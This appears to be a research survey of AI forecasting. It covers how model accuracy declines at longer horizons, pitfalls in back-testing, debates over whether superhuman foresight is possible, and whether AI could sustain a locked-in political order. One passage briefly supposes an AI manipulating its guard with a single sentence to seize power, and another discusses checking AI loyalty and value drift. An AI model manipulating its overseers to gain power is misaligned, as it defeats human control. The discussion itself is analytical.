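By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. Alexander now thinks learning how this success declines on other kinds of question is more important. One example is conditional forecasts, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

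### Stronger models, worse long-range forecasts

The most detailed study of how AI forecast accuracy changes with distance into the future compares AI models with one another, not with people. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had 28 models forecast the course of games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival empires build cities, collect taxes and fight wars. The researchers stopped each game, played by computer players, at a certain turn and described its state in words. They then asked each model to forecast an empire's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score at seven distances into the future.

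For each quantity, a model gave five numbers. It put a 10% chance on the outcome being below the first, a 25% chance on it being below the second, and so on for 50%, 75% and 90%. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome will be above each possible threshold. Lower is better, as with the Brier score.

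Merrill and colleagues then ranked the models by accuracy and by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard AI tests. A correlation of +1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 would mean they were exactly opposite. The correlation fell from +0.67 at the shortest distance, where stronger models tended to forecast better, to −0.42 at the longest, where they tended to forecast worse.

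The second figure is barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from −0.72 to −0.02. But the pattern also appeared among ten OpenAI models alone, so it does not merely reflect differences between companies. It appeared only for quantities that can fall. Treasuries lost more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games, and empires often lost land, people and cities. At the longest distance, the correlation was negative for all four, though only slightly for cities and population. It was positive for the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and for the overall score, which rarely falls for long.

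### Fast growth that stops

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. In each, infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure slowed their spread, then peaked and declined. Models received 60 days of rising numbers, with no indication of what they measured, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, the researchers made similar series that grew by a steady amount instead of a steady percentage, then dropped suddenly. The table shows these results with others from real data.

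| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Steady growth, then a drop | 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005 | 3 years | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 1–4 years | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–62 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
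| US measles cases, 1928–62 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

A sudden drop alone did not make stronger models worse. (An appendix describes the control's correlation as null instead of positive, but on either account the reversal did not appear.) They did worse when fast growth was followed by a break, because they are better at recognising exponential growth and extend it further. Suppose that 100 people a day catch a disease and the number grows by 10% a day. A forecaster who extends this trend expects about 1,700 daily cases after 30 days and 49 billion, about six times the world's population, after 210 days. If the number had grown by ten a day instead, she would expect 2,200 after 210 days, and a break in the trend could not make her wrong by much more than that.

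The stronger models gave wider ranges, so this was not overconfidence. The top of the range rose a great deal while the bottom hardly moved. This was partly an improvement, because most forecasts were too low and stronger models made this mistake less often. At 16 weeks, 79% of measles outcomes were above the number that models on average gave only a 10% chance of being exceeded. The stronger models' average scores were still worse because they occasionally overshot by enormous amounts. Three of the models had an average error above 100,000 cases, while the best had errors of about 400.

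Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Both greater size and this training made long-range forecasts of the simulated epidemics worse. The training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

### Why yes/no questions hide the problem

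On yes/no questions about the same games, stronger models forecast better (correlation +0.45). This was not because those questions were easier. For quantities that can fall, Merrill and colleagues turned the models' numerical forecasts into yes/no forecasts, and the correlation was +0.50 under the Brier score but −0.51 under CRPS. The same forecasts made stronger models look better or worse depending on the score.

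In an invented example, two towns each have 100 cases of a disease, and a month later one has 50 and the other 1,000. Two forecasters cannot tell the towns apart, so each gives both towns the same forecast. Both forecasters expect 50 cases if an outbreak fades, but they disagree about how likely it is to grow and by how much.

| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 200 cases | 30% | 50% |
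| Number of cases if that happens | 500 | 10,000 |
| Average Brier score for "more than 200 cases" | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average CRPS | 381 | 2,488 |

The bold forecaster has a better Brier score on whether cases will exceed 200, but her CRPS is more than six times worse. Her Brier score would be the same if she had forecast 10 million cases instead of 10,000, because it measures only how well she predicted whether cases would exceed 200.

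Which score matters depends on the decision. A hospital should prefer the bold forecaster if it only needs to know whether it will run out of beds, and the cautious one if it orders supplies in proportion to the worst case. ForecastBench has only yes/no questions, so it can't be used to detect such errors, though the institute planned to add range questions in autumn 2026.

### When naming the data helped

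In the main tests on real data, models saw only numbers and weren't told what the numbers measured. That information could help, since someone who knows that a series shows an epidemic also knows that the epidemic must end. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with labels.

For COVID-19, naming the country and starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, so stronger models did better again. The label also removed the reversal for house prices, but only weakened it for the simulated epidemics. For measles, one sentence saying that the numbers showed a communicable disease changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

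The label made no difference to forecasts of hyperinflation, although models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them. Its central forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

The COVID-19 result is hard to interpret because a model given the country and date may be reproducing outcomes from its training data. The measles result is better evidence that general knowledge helps, since the label did not include the disease, state or year.

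### How far the result reaches

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth was known to have stopped. They did not choose the measles seasons for this reason, but measles outbreaks always peak and decline. Influenza outbreaks also peak and decline, but stronger models did no worse than weaker ones at forecasting them, probably because influenza cases grew much less before falling.

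When fast growth continues, cautious forecasts do worse than bold ones. Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that within the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, and it did so in November. A model that extended recent trends might have done better. A long-range forecaster needs some idea of when growth will stop, and can rarely get it from the numbers alone.

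The models in the study also couldn't do research, and in the tests on real data most of them used little or no step-by-step reasoning. More reasoning might not have helped. In the game, the reversal was if anything stronger among models that reasoned at length, and when the researchers let three leading models think longer about measles, their long-range scores hardly changed. But nobody has run these tests on complete forecasting systems such as Cassi's, and companies have since released stronger models. No people took part, so the study can't show whether people would have made smaller errors.

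### Six months of share prices

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also separates shorter forecasts from longer ones, although its longest horizon is only 126 trading days, or about six months. The models received prices and news up to a certain date and predicted how much a share would rise or fall. A forecast in the wrong direction scored zero, while one in the right direction scored up to 100, depending on how close it was to the actual change. For example, a forecast of a 3% rise scored 75 if the share rose by 5%.

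| Model | 1–10 trading days | 21–126 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model trained for the task | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| Smaller model trained for the task | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The two specially trained models did slightly worse at the longer distances, while GLM-5.3 did clearly better. But GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, after every date from which it had to forecast, so its training data may have included some of the answers. Its average score was about 64 for forecasts made from May 2025 to February 2026, but only 28 for those made from March to June 2026. A simple rule that recent price trends will continue scored about the same throughout, so the later period was probably not much harder. The specially trained models' training data could not have included the answers, because Guo and colleagues started with a model released before the test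 period began and trained it on prices only up to 2023. These models' scores fell by only two or three points between the first test period and the last.

The trained models are therefore the better guide to how accuracy changes with distance, and their results suggest a modest decline over six months. This is uncertain, because Guo and colleagues do not report the simple rule's score at each distance. They also kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. When they included every case from the last period, the larger model's score fell from 54 to 35, compared with 28 for the simple rule, so share prices are much less predictable than the scores in the table suggest.

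### Why longer horizons are nearly untested

AI systems will give forecasts for decades ahead. Alexander asked two of them whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. This agreement shows that the three reason in similar ways, perhaps from similar evidence, but nobody can check whether they are right until 2040. Alexander trusted the same systems less when they gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, partly because there is little evidence about how accurate they are on unusual long-range questions.

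The first ten-year forecasts by AI models on ForecastBench, made in 2024, will resolve in 2034. By then the models will be long obsolete. Human forecasters don't pose this problem because they change much less in ten years.

The quicker alternative is back-testing, in which researchers pretend it is some earlier date and ask a model what will happen next. A fair back-test can only use events the model has not read about, so it must start after the model's training data ends. That leaves a few months to test for the newest models and several years only for old ones, whose failures would tell researchers little about current models. To back-test a 25-year forecast today, researchers would need a capable model trained only on text written before the end of 2001, when far less text existed in digital form.

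*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why even short back-tests are easy to get wrong. One problem is that the choice of questions can give away the answers. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a birthday she would have reached in 2026. A model given this question in a 2025 back-test can deduce that she did not, because the answer could be known by then only if she had already died.

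This problem gets worse with distance. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can have a known answer today only if the war has already begun, so the correct answer to any such question in a back-test is always yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by now, which excludes any question whose deadline is still in the future.

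Search engines can also reveal what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic. This would give a strong hint to a model asked to forecast from 2018 the main risks of the next five years. A model's stated training cutoff is not fully reliable either. One version of GPT-4o, supposedly trained on data up to October 2023, could give the date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in mid-November. It may have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed the visit.

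Luck is also a problem when all the questions cover the same short period. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who had won the 2024 election. A forecaster who picked one candidate and made every other forecast fit had about an even chance of scoring very well on those questions.

Simulations avoid most of these problems, because nobody can have read about a game that has not been played. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is also using Freeciv to study conditional forecasts, because researchers can return to a saved game and change one thing. The researchers cannot yet say how a hundred turns of a strategy game compare with ten or twenty-five years of real history.

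## How far ahead could a superhuman forecaster see?

No AI system has a scored record of forecasting decades ahead, so any answer rests on argument and extrapolation. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that some outcomes are unpredictable in principle. They disagree about how close the best human forecasters are to the limit of predictability, and about whether a better forecaster would see slightly further ahead or several times as far.

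### The argument from chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Nothing about the future would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that no intelligence could obtain such knowledge. They define a superintelligence as a mind with unlimited thinking power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics, so any limit they find also applies to weaker systems.

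Some tasks leave little room to do better than people, either because they are very easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because they are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Heninger and Johnson call the hard case a "low ceiling" and argue that predicting chaotic systems is an example, because no measurement is perfect.

Averages often stay predictable even in chaotic systems, and a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. For example, a forecaster who cannot say who will win an election in 20 years might still know how often governments lose elections. But in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably, as this one would if a coup ended elections.

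The argument is weakest where it moves from physics to politics. Heninger and Johnson find chaos in single neurons and small networks of neurons, and think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, wherever the brain's activity is chaotic. Yet people are often predictable for much longer than that. For example, we can predict that someone will probably go to work on Monday without being able to predict their neurons. So we can't infer much from fast chaos in the brain about how quickly uncertainty grows in politics.

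Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, repeats a more direct historical example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, and nobody can say how. No forecaster in 1870 could have known the sex of three people not yet conceived, so some of the century was unpredictable, but a forecaster might still have foreseen that industry would spread.

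Chaos also doesn't imply that the limit is near human ability. Weather was just as chaotic before weather satellites existed, and forecasts have improved a great deal since then.

AI Impacts accepts that chaos rules out some feats. For example, an AI could not choose one sentence to say to its guard and foresee the long chain of events by which that sentence would bring it to power. But a superintelligence could still have a large advantage, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. It could also avoid chaos or keep correcting for it, as good pinball players do. This argument is stronger for power than for foresight, because an agent that corrects its course every day can succeed without knowing what will happen in 30 years.

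### Does intelligence matter less for distant goals?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science. But they argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a decision-maker has to look. Predicting more distant events takes more skill and data up to a point, after which events are so uncertain that a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated method. A superhuman forecaster's advantage should therefore be largest at middle distances and shrink beyond them.

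In their main example, a company run entirely by AI competes with one that has a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. They expect the AI engineers to be very valuable and an AI chief executive to add little, if anything. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests.

| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above the average | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
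|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors and lawyers score higher on these tests than most of the leaders, although leaders make longer-range decisions and usually earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability the tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

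AI Impacts objects that the skill needed for the best possible decision does not have to fall with distance, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is hard. Instead, the benefit of each further gain in intelligence falls. The Swedish scores also have a simpler explanation, which is that companies may have to trade intelligence against charisma or other qualities when they choose a leader. The leaders would then not be the most intelligent candidates, even if intelligence is useful to them.

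The scores do not fit the theory very well either. Heads of large companies score higher than heads of small ones, and nearly as high as lawyers, though they presumably make longer-range decisions. Differences of less than one standard deviation between groups of people also can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than many people expect, but that the argument gives no reason to think it is near zero.

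Barak and Edelman also point out that an AI system learning by trial and error gets less useful feedback as its plans become longer, if it finds out only at the end whether a plan worked. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 36% of 20-step plans reach the end, but only 0.6% of 100-step plans do. In chess a program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in real life. An AI forecaster might therefore remain well below the limit of predictability for distant events because it cannot practise.

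### Are people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. They think that most of the remaining error in forecasting is irreducible and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools.

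In an interview with EFF, a digital-rights group, Narayanan gave two general reasons why AI might not become much better than professionals. In medicine, doctors are limited by knowledge that researchers have yet to discover, and thinking faster would not supply it. In other work, such as writing, people may already be about as good as it is possible to be. The difference matters for forecasting because new research or better data can overcome the first limit but not the second.

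AI now matches the best human forecasters on questions a few months ahead, but this does not settle whether it will surpass them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to reach that level and stay there, while their critics would expect it to keep improving.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, agrees that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to place the limit at the human level. The reply compares assuming that today's best is the maximum to seeing the fastest human runner and concluding that nothing can go faster. Evolution didn't select people for forecasting accuracy, and the best forecasters have kept improving. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 might have placed it at professional pundits, and in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and both guesses would have been too low.

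People have repeatedly placed the limit too low, but that history doesn't show how much room remains. Runners have also kept breaking records, but by smaller and smaller margins. AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves writes that AI will eventually become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting, because the world is too chaotic. He relies partly on a 2010 study he coauthored, which found that prediction markets' typical errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports, and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. Reeves expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next couple of years, but says his predictions may not hold for a true superintelligence.

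Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is an unusually bad test, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Even knowing both teams' win-loss records improved the football forecasts by only about twice as much as the market then added. He calculates that prediction markets' Brier score in sport is about 0.04 better than always saying 50%. Metaculus's professional forecasters, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, beat their baseline by about 0.13. Reeves and his coauthors had anticipated part of this objection by looking only at games between winning and losing teams, where the market's advantage was still small.

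Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters instead of levelling off near them. He uses three analogies to estimate how far. In each, he assumes that the best possible AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance did, then estimates the probability it would give to events that prediction markets put at 50% and that then happen. The last column shows the skill his estimates imply if the AI is well calibrated and half the events happen.

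| Assumed size of the improvement | AI's average probability for the events that happen | Skill where the market has none |
|---|---|---|
| From a simple model to a prediction market | 54% | 8% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | 56% | 12% |
| From the best human chess players to near-perfect play | 62% | 24% |

A forecaster could raise the figure from 50% to 62% by giving about 75% to half the events and 25% to the rest, provided the events happened at those rates. This would be valuable to anyone who had to act on questions that the market priced at 50%. The estimates are weak, as Alexander acknowledges. They depend on rough conversions between different scores, and the chess analogy assumes that people are as far from the limit in forecasting as they are in chess, which has no chance or hidden information. The estimates also don't cover how the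 advantage would change over ten or 50 years.

### Larger models of the world

Sotala explains how an AI could improve on human experts. He cites research by Klein which found that people who imagine how a situation will develop usually track about three causes and six steps. Computer models can include thousands of variables, though combining very different kinds of knowledge in one model remains difficult. An AI could also investigate many parts of a question at once and share the results immediately, whereas human teammates have to read and write to one another.

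A forecaster may not need a vast model to predict much more. In one of Klein's cases, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism by considering inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts named only two of the three and relied mostly on their politics. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. With an explicit model, he could have added the government's caution as another variable and tried again. This is only one case, and people tend to remember the forecasts that worked.

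Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, where superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants looking 100 days ahead. He infers that moderately larger models could bring drastic gains. But Satopää and colleagues attribute about half of the superforecasters' advantage over trained teams to less noise, and a forecaster who has removed all her noise can gain nothing more from that source.

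The result also fits two descriptions of superforecasters' advantage. They may have seen 200 days further than other people, or three times as far. These descriptions are equivalent within the first year. But if ordinary forecasters can manage a task ten years ahead, superforecasters could manage it about ten and a half years ahead if their advantage is a fixed 200 days, or 30 years ahead if it is threefold.

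### Extra years or a longer reach

Suppose that skill falls by half every D years, starting from S. If forecasts are useful only while skill stays above some minimum, then

usable horizon = D × log₂(S ÷ minimum skill)

The table uses invented numbers and a minimum of 5%.

| Forecaster | Skill at the start | Time for skill to halve | Usable horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 40% | 10 years | 30 years |
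| AI with twice the initial skill | 80% | 10 years | 40 years |
| AI with perfect initial skill | 100% | 10 years | 43 years |
| AI whose skill decays half as fast | 40% | 20 years | 60 years |

Doubling a forecaster's initial skill extends the horizon by ten years, however long it was before. Skill cannot exceed 100%, so even perfect initial skill extends the horizon by only 13 years. Halving the rate at which skill decays doubles the horizon.

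The choice of ten years has some basis in the 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues. Skill on borders fell from 36% at ten years to 12% at 25, halving about every nine and a half years. On proliferation, the experts' skill fell from 67% to 50%, a rate that would halve it about every 36 years. That figure is very uncertain, since rounding in the published scores alone could put it anywhere from about 27 to 300 years.

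Greater intelligence raises initial skill more easily than it slows decay. In the earlier example of two parties with a 10% yearly chance of changing places, a forecaster who knows which party governs and how often power changes hands can't improve her forecast by thinking harder. To forecast further ahead, she would have to find a longer-lasting cause that explains when power changes hands, such as a steady shift in the ages of voters. If no such cause exists, the decay comes from the process itself, and no forecaster can slow it.

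Better data has a similar effect to higher initial skill if small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecaster's picture of world politics doubled every year, data a thousand times more precise would extend her forecasts by about 10 years, and data a million times more precise by about 20. If they doubled every month, the gains would be about 10 and 20 months. Nobody has measured the doubling time for politics, or shown that a single one exists.

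### How many breaks give warning?

Many long-range forecasts fail because a pattern suddenly breaks. If patterns break at a rate of 2% a year and a forecaster foresees none of the breaks, her forecast that a pattern will continue has a 90% chance of holding for only about five years. A forecaster who foresees some breaks can be wrong only about the rest. If she foresees a share q of them and λ is the yearly rate of breaks, her forecast is 90% safe for

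0.105 ÷ (λ × (1 − q)) years

This assumes that she can see every foreseeable break from the start, however distant. The last column uses the more cautious assumption that signs of a break appear at most ten years before it.

| Share of breaks foreseen | 90% safe for, if signs are visible from the start | 90% safe for, if signs appear at most ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 5 years |
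| 15% | 6 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 53 years | 14 years |
| 99% | 527 years | 15 years |

The share of breaks that leave signs in advance matters more than anything else in this calculation. Foreseeing half the breaks instead of none adds about five years, while foreseeing 90% instead of half adds more than 40. But early signs are just as important as numerous ones. If an army stops paying its soldiers two years before a coup, a superhuman forecaster may predict the coup two years ahead and still have had no way to predict it 20 years ahead. (The figure of 527 years also assumes that the 2% rate itself stays the same for centuries, which is hard to believe.)

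Signs are also rarely conclusive. Of 1,000 patterns that break at 2% a year, about 95 will break within five years. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of the patterns that will break in that time and 10% of those that won't. It will appear in about 176 patterns, of which only about 86 will break. The forecaster should then give about a 49% chance of breaking to patterns with the sign and about 1% to those without it. These forecasts are much better than giving every pattern 9.5%, but they still leave her far from knowing which patterns will break.

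The 25-year study gives a rough measure of human skill. A hypothetical forecaster might foresee some of the changes with certainty, raise no false alarms and give every other case the same probability. To match the experts' skill at 25 years, she would have to foresee about half of the proliferation events or about 15% of the border changes. The difference makes sense because a weapons programme takes years, while a border can move after a brief war.

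These shares may understate what was possible, because the participants answered quickly and could not read the secret files of the governments concerned. Unless they were lucky, which is possible with so few events, the share of changes that left signs was at least as high as the share they detected, and it could have been much higher.

Some long-range questions may depend mostly on facts that already hold but that nobody yet understands. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He suggests that a genius who fully understood AI and economics might answer it with little uncertainty, since the answer depends on how far present methods can go and whether cheap AI labour will replace people or make their work more valuable. He may be too optimistic, because a war or a political decision could also change the answer. But a superhuman forecaster would have the most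 room to outdo people on questions of this kind, because she could do so without having to foresee chance events.

### Four curves through the same data

The next table shows four curves that pass exactly through the proliferation experts' skill at ten and 25 years.

| How skill falls | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the same percentage every year | 73% | 67% | 50% | 31% | 12% |
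| By a fifth each time the distance doubles | 83% | 67% | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| Towards a floor of 40% | 77% | 67% | 50% | 42% | 40% |
| Faster and faster | 69% | 67% | 50% | 18% | under 1% |

All four are plausible. Skill would fall by the same percentage every year if present conditions lost their influence on events at a steady rate. It would level off at a floor if some countries had lasting reasons never to want a bomb and a forecaster could identify those countries. It would fall faster and faster if small errors took decades to grow large enough to matter.

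The five-year forecasts are weak evidence for choosing between the curves, because only one proliferation event took place within five years of a forecast. At 100 years the curves range from almost no skill to 40%. That range reflects only the uncertainty about human experts and doesn't account for the possibility that an AI could do better.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could start by comparing successive AI systems at several distances. Suppose a new system is as accurate at six months as the old one was at three. If its accuracy at 24 months matches the old system's at 21, the improvement has added a fixed three months, as the argument from chaos implies. If its accuracy at 24 months instead matches the old system's at 12, its reach has doubled, and the case for a high ceiling becomes much stronger. ForecastBench and Metaculus could run this comparison over one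 or two years, though the result might not hold for decades.

A long plateau in forecast accuracy would be evidence for a low ceiling, especially if AI systems kept improving at other tasks and very different systems failed on the same questions, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did. Even then, the systems might share a blind spot because they learned from much the same text.

If AI forecasters beat prediction markets by a growing margin, that would be evidence for a high ceiling. Dominus found that most entries on ForecastBench did worse than the market price, but this is weak evidence for a low ceiling, because they were mainly ordinary language models and not the best forecasting systems. On the other side, Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that the founder of a forecasting start-up told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which is almost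 16 doublings. A gambler who staked everything on fair coin flips would have about one chance in 65,000 of winning 16 in a row. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a trader chosen in advance, but a more likely one for someone people hear about because he won. Seven months of profits are also weak evidence of an ability to forecast ten years ahead.

The most useful evidence would come from testing whether an AI can predict breaks such as coups, defaults and border changes. Researchers could collect past breaks, add similar cases in which no break occurred, and give the AI only documents written 5, 10 or 25 years earlier. If it could tell the cases apart 25 years ahead, and had not learned the outcomes in training, many breaks must leave early signs. If it failed, there might be no early signs, or nobody might have recorded them. The test can therefore prove that the ceiling on forecasting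 is higher than people thought, but not that it is low. Proving that it is low would require rerunning history, which researchers can do only in simulated societies.

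## How far ahead could an AI-run political order reliably see?

Some researchers think advanced AI could sustain a political order for millions of years by doing most of the forecasting, planning and enforcement. Political forecasts usually lose much of their skill within a few decades, so nobody could foresee at the start what such an order would face for nearly all of its existence. How much this would endanger the order depends on how much its survival relies on foresight.

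In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research group Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most thorough case that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve a detailed version of almost any set of values. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that AGI-based institutions could pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They use "lock-in" to mean an event after which far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. Lock-in therefore makes only some features of the distant future predictable. For example, the planners of a locked-in theocracy might be able to predict its religion 10,000 years ahead, but not its population.

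### Does the case rely on foresight?

According to Finnveden and colleagues, governments have fallen or changed course because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies and ideas, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems don't age, and copies stored in many places could replace any that an accident destroyed. If officials were unsure what the founding values required in a new situation, they could start an unchanged copy of the original AI and ask it. Loyal AI systems could outnumber potential rebels and watch them closely enough to stop them from building weapons or a rival power.

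None of these defences requires anyone to know what will happen. Finnveden and colleagues assume AI of roughly human intelligence, because they think superintelligence is unimportant to their argument. To judge whether an institution is stable, they imagine an observer who has seen the histories of millions of similar civilisations but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. By this definition, a stable order has to survive whoever is born, but it doesn't have to predict the birth of the next Hitler or Mao.

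Foresight still matters for checking that an AI system will stay loyal, because supervisors can test it only in situations they have thought of. Simulating decades of experience would also be expensive. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system closely whenever something unprecedented happens, or choosing an option that is imperfect but safe. They are less sure of this part of their case and admit that they cannot rule out every way in which an AI system's values might drift.

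Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, relies more on prediction. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast "over longer time horizons", which would make leaders less likely to lose power by mistake. He also expects that society could predict and manage almost any environmental risk. The evidence on chaos supports the claim about managing risks better than the claim about predicting them. For example, strong buildings protect people from hurricanes that nobody could have forecast two months earlier. Forecasting is only one of the things MacAskill describes that could help a regime last, along with leaders who never die, citizens designed to be loyal, and the absence of rivals.

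MacAskill also explains how an order could begin with little foresight. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, with each later period twice as long as the last. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 95% chance of success, leaders have a 60% chance of completing ten stages, which cover about 10,000 years. But at a constant 95%, the process will eventually fail. The order has a good chance of lasting indefinitely only if each stage is safer than the one before, despite being longer. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves at every stage, the chance of never failing is about 90%.

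The tenth stage alone would last about 5,000 years. Nothing in the record of forecasting suggests that leaders could become confident about such a period by predicting its events, so their confidence would have to come from being able to survive events they had not predicted.

### Four things planners would want to know

How far ahead an AI-run political order could see depends on what its planners want to predict. Nobody has measured these horizons for such an order, so the ones in the table are inferences from the evidence on human forecasters, AI systems and natural limits on prediction.

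| What planners want to know | Example | Plausible horizon (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting constraints and slow trends | The number of people of working age | 20 to 50 years for most social trends, a century or more for some physical limits |
| How often known kinds of shock happen | The number of coups per decade | Several decades, if the causes stay much the same |
| The date and form of a particular shock | Which general will attempt a coup, and when | Months to a few years, or 10 to 25 years if preparations are long and visible |
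| Kinds of event that nobody has seen | A weapon based on undiscovered physics | None |

The first estimate is based mainly on how accurate past population and economic forecasts have been. Some physical facts, such as the positions of the planets, can be predicted much further ahead, but they rarely determine whether a government survives.

The rate of coups or financial crises can be predictable even when individual events are not, like averages in chaotic systems, as long as the rate doesn't change. A new political order would probably change many of the causes of these events, so old rates might no longer apply. Rates of rare shocks are also hard to estimate because there is little data. If a shock comes once a century on average, 1,000 years of records will contain about ten cases, and the estimated rate will typically be wrong by about a third.

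The best evidence that particular shocks can be foreseen long in advance is that specialists recognised some future nuclear powers 25 years ahead. Most coups and market crashes probably come with much less warning. A superhuman forecaster might see further ahead, but how much further depends on how many shocks have early signs.

Christian Tarsney writes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the threats to humanity's survival that worry people most today were largely unimaginable a century ago. "Unimaginable" is slightly too strong, since novelists had already written about atomic bombs and robot revolts, but nobody then could have given useful probabilities for these threats or told a government how to prepare for them. A forecaster today can set aside some probability for surprises without knowing what they will be.

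Tarsney also knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead, and finds few examples of anyone successfully predicting the distant future. Founders of dynasties are a possible exception, since they may have foreseen some effects of their actions on distant heirs.

### The odds of lasting 10,000 years

Suppose that unforeseen shocks fatal to the order occur at random, once every 1,000 years on average. The chance that none occurs in T years is then exp(−T/1,000). For 10,000 years, this is exp(−10), or about 0.005%. The table gives the chance of survival for other rates and periods.

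| Average time between fatal surprises | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% | 0.005% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | almost zero |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 37% | almost zero |
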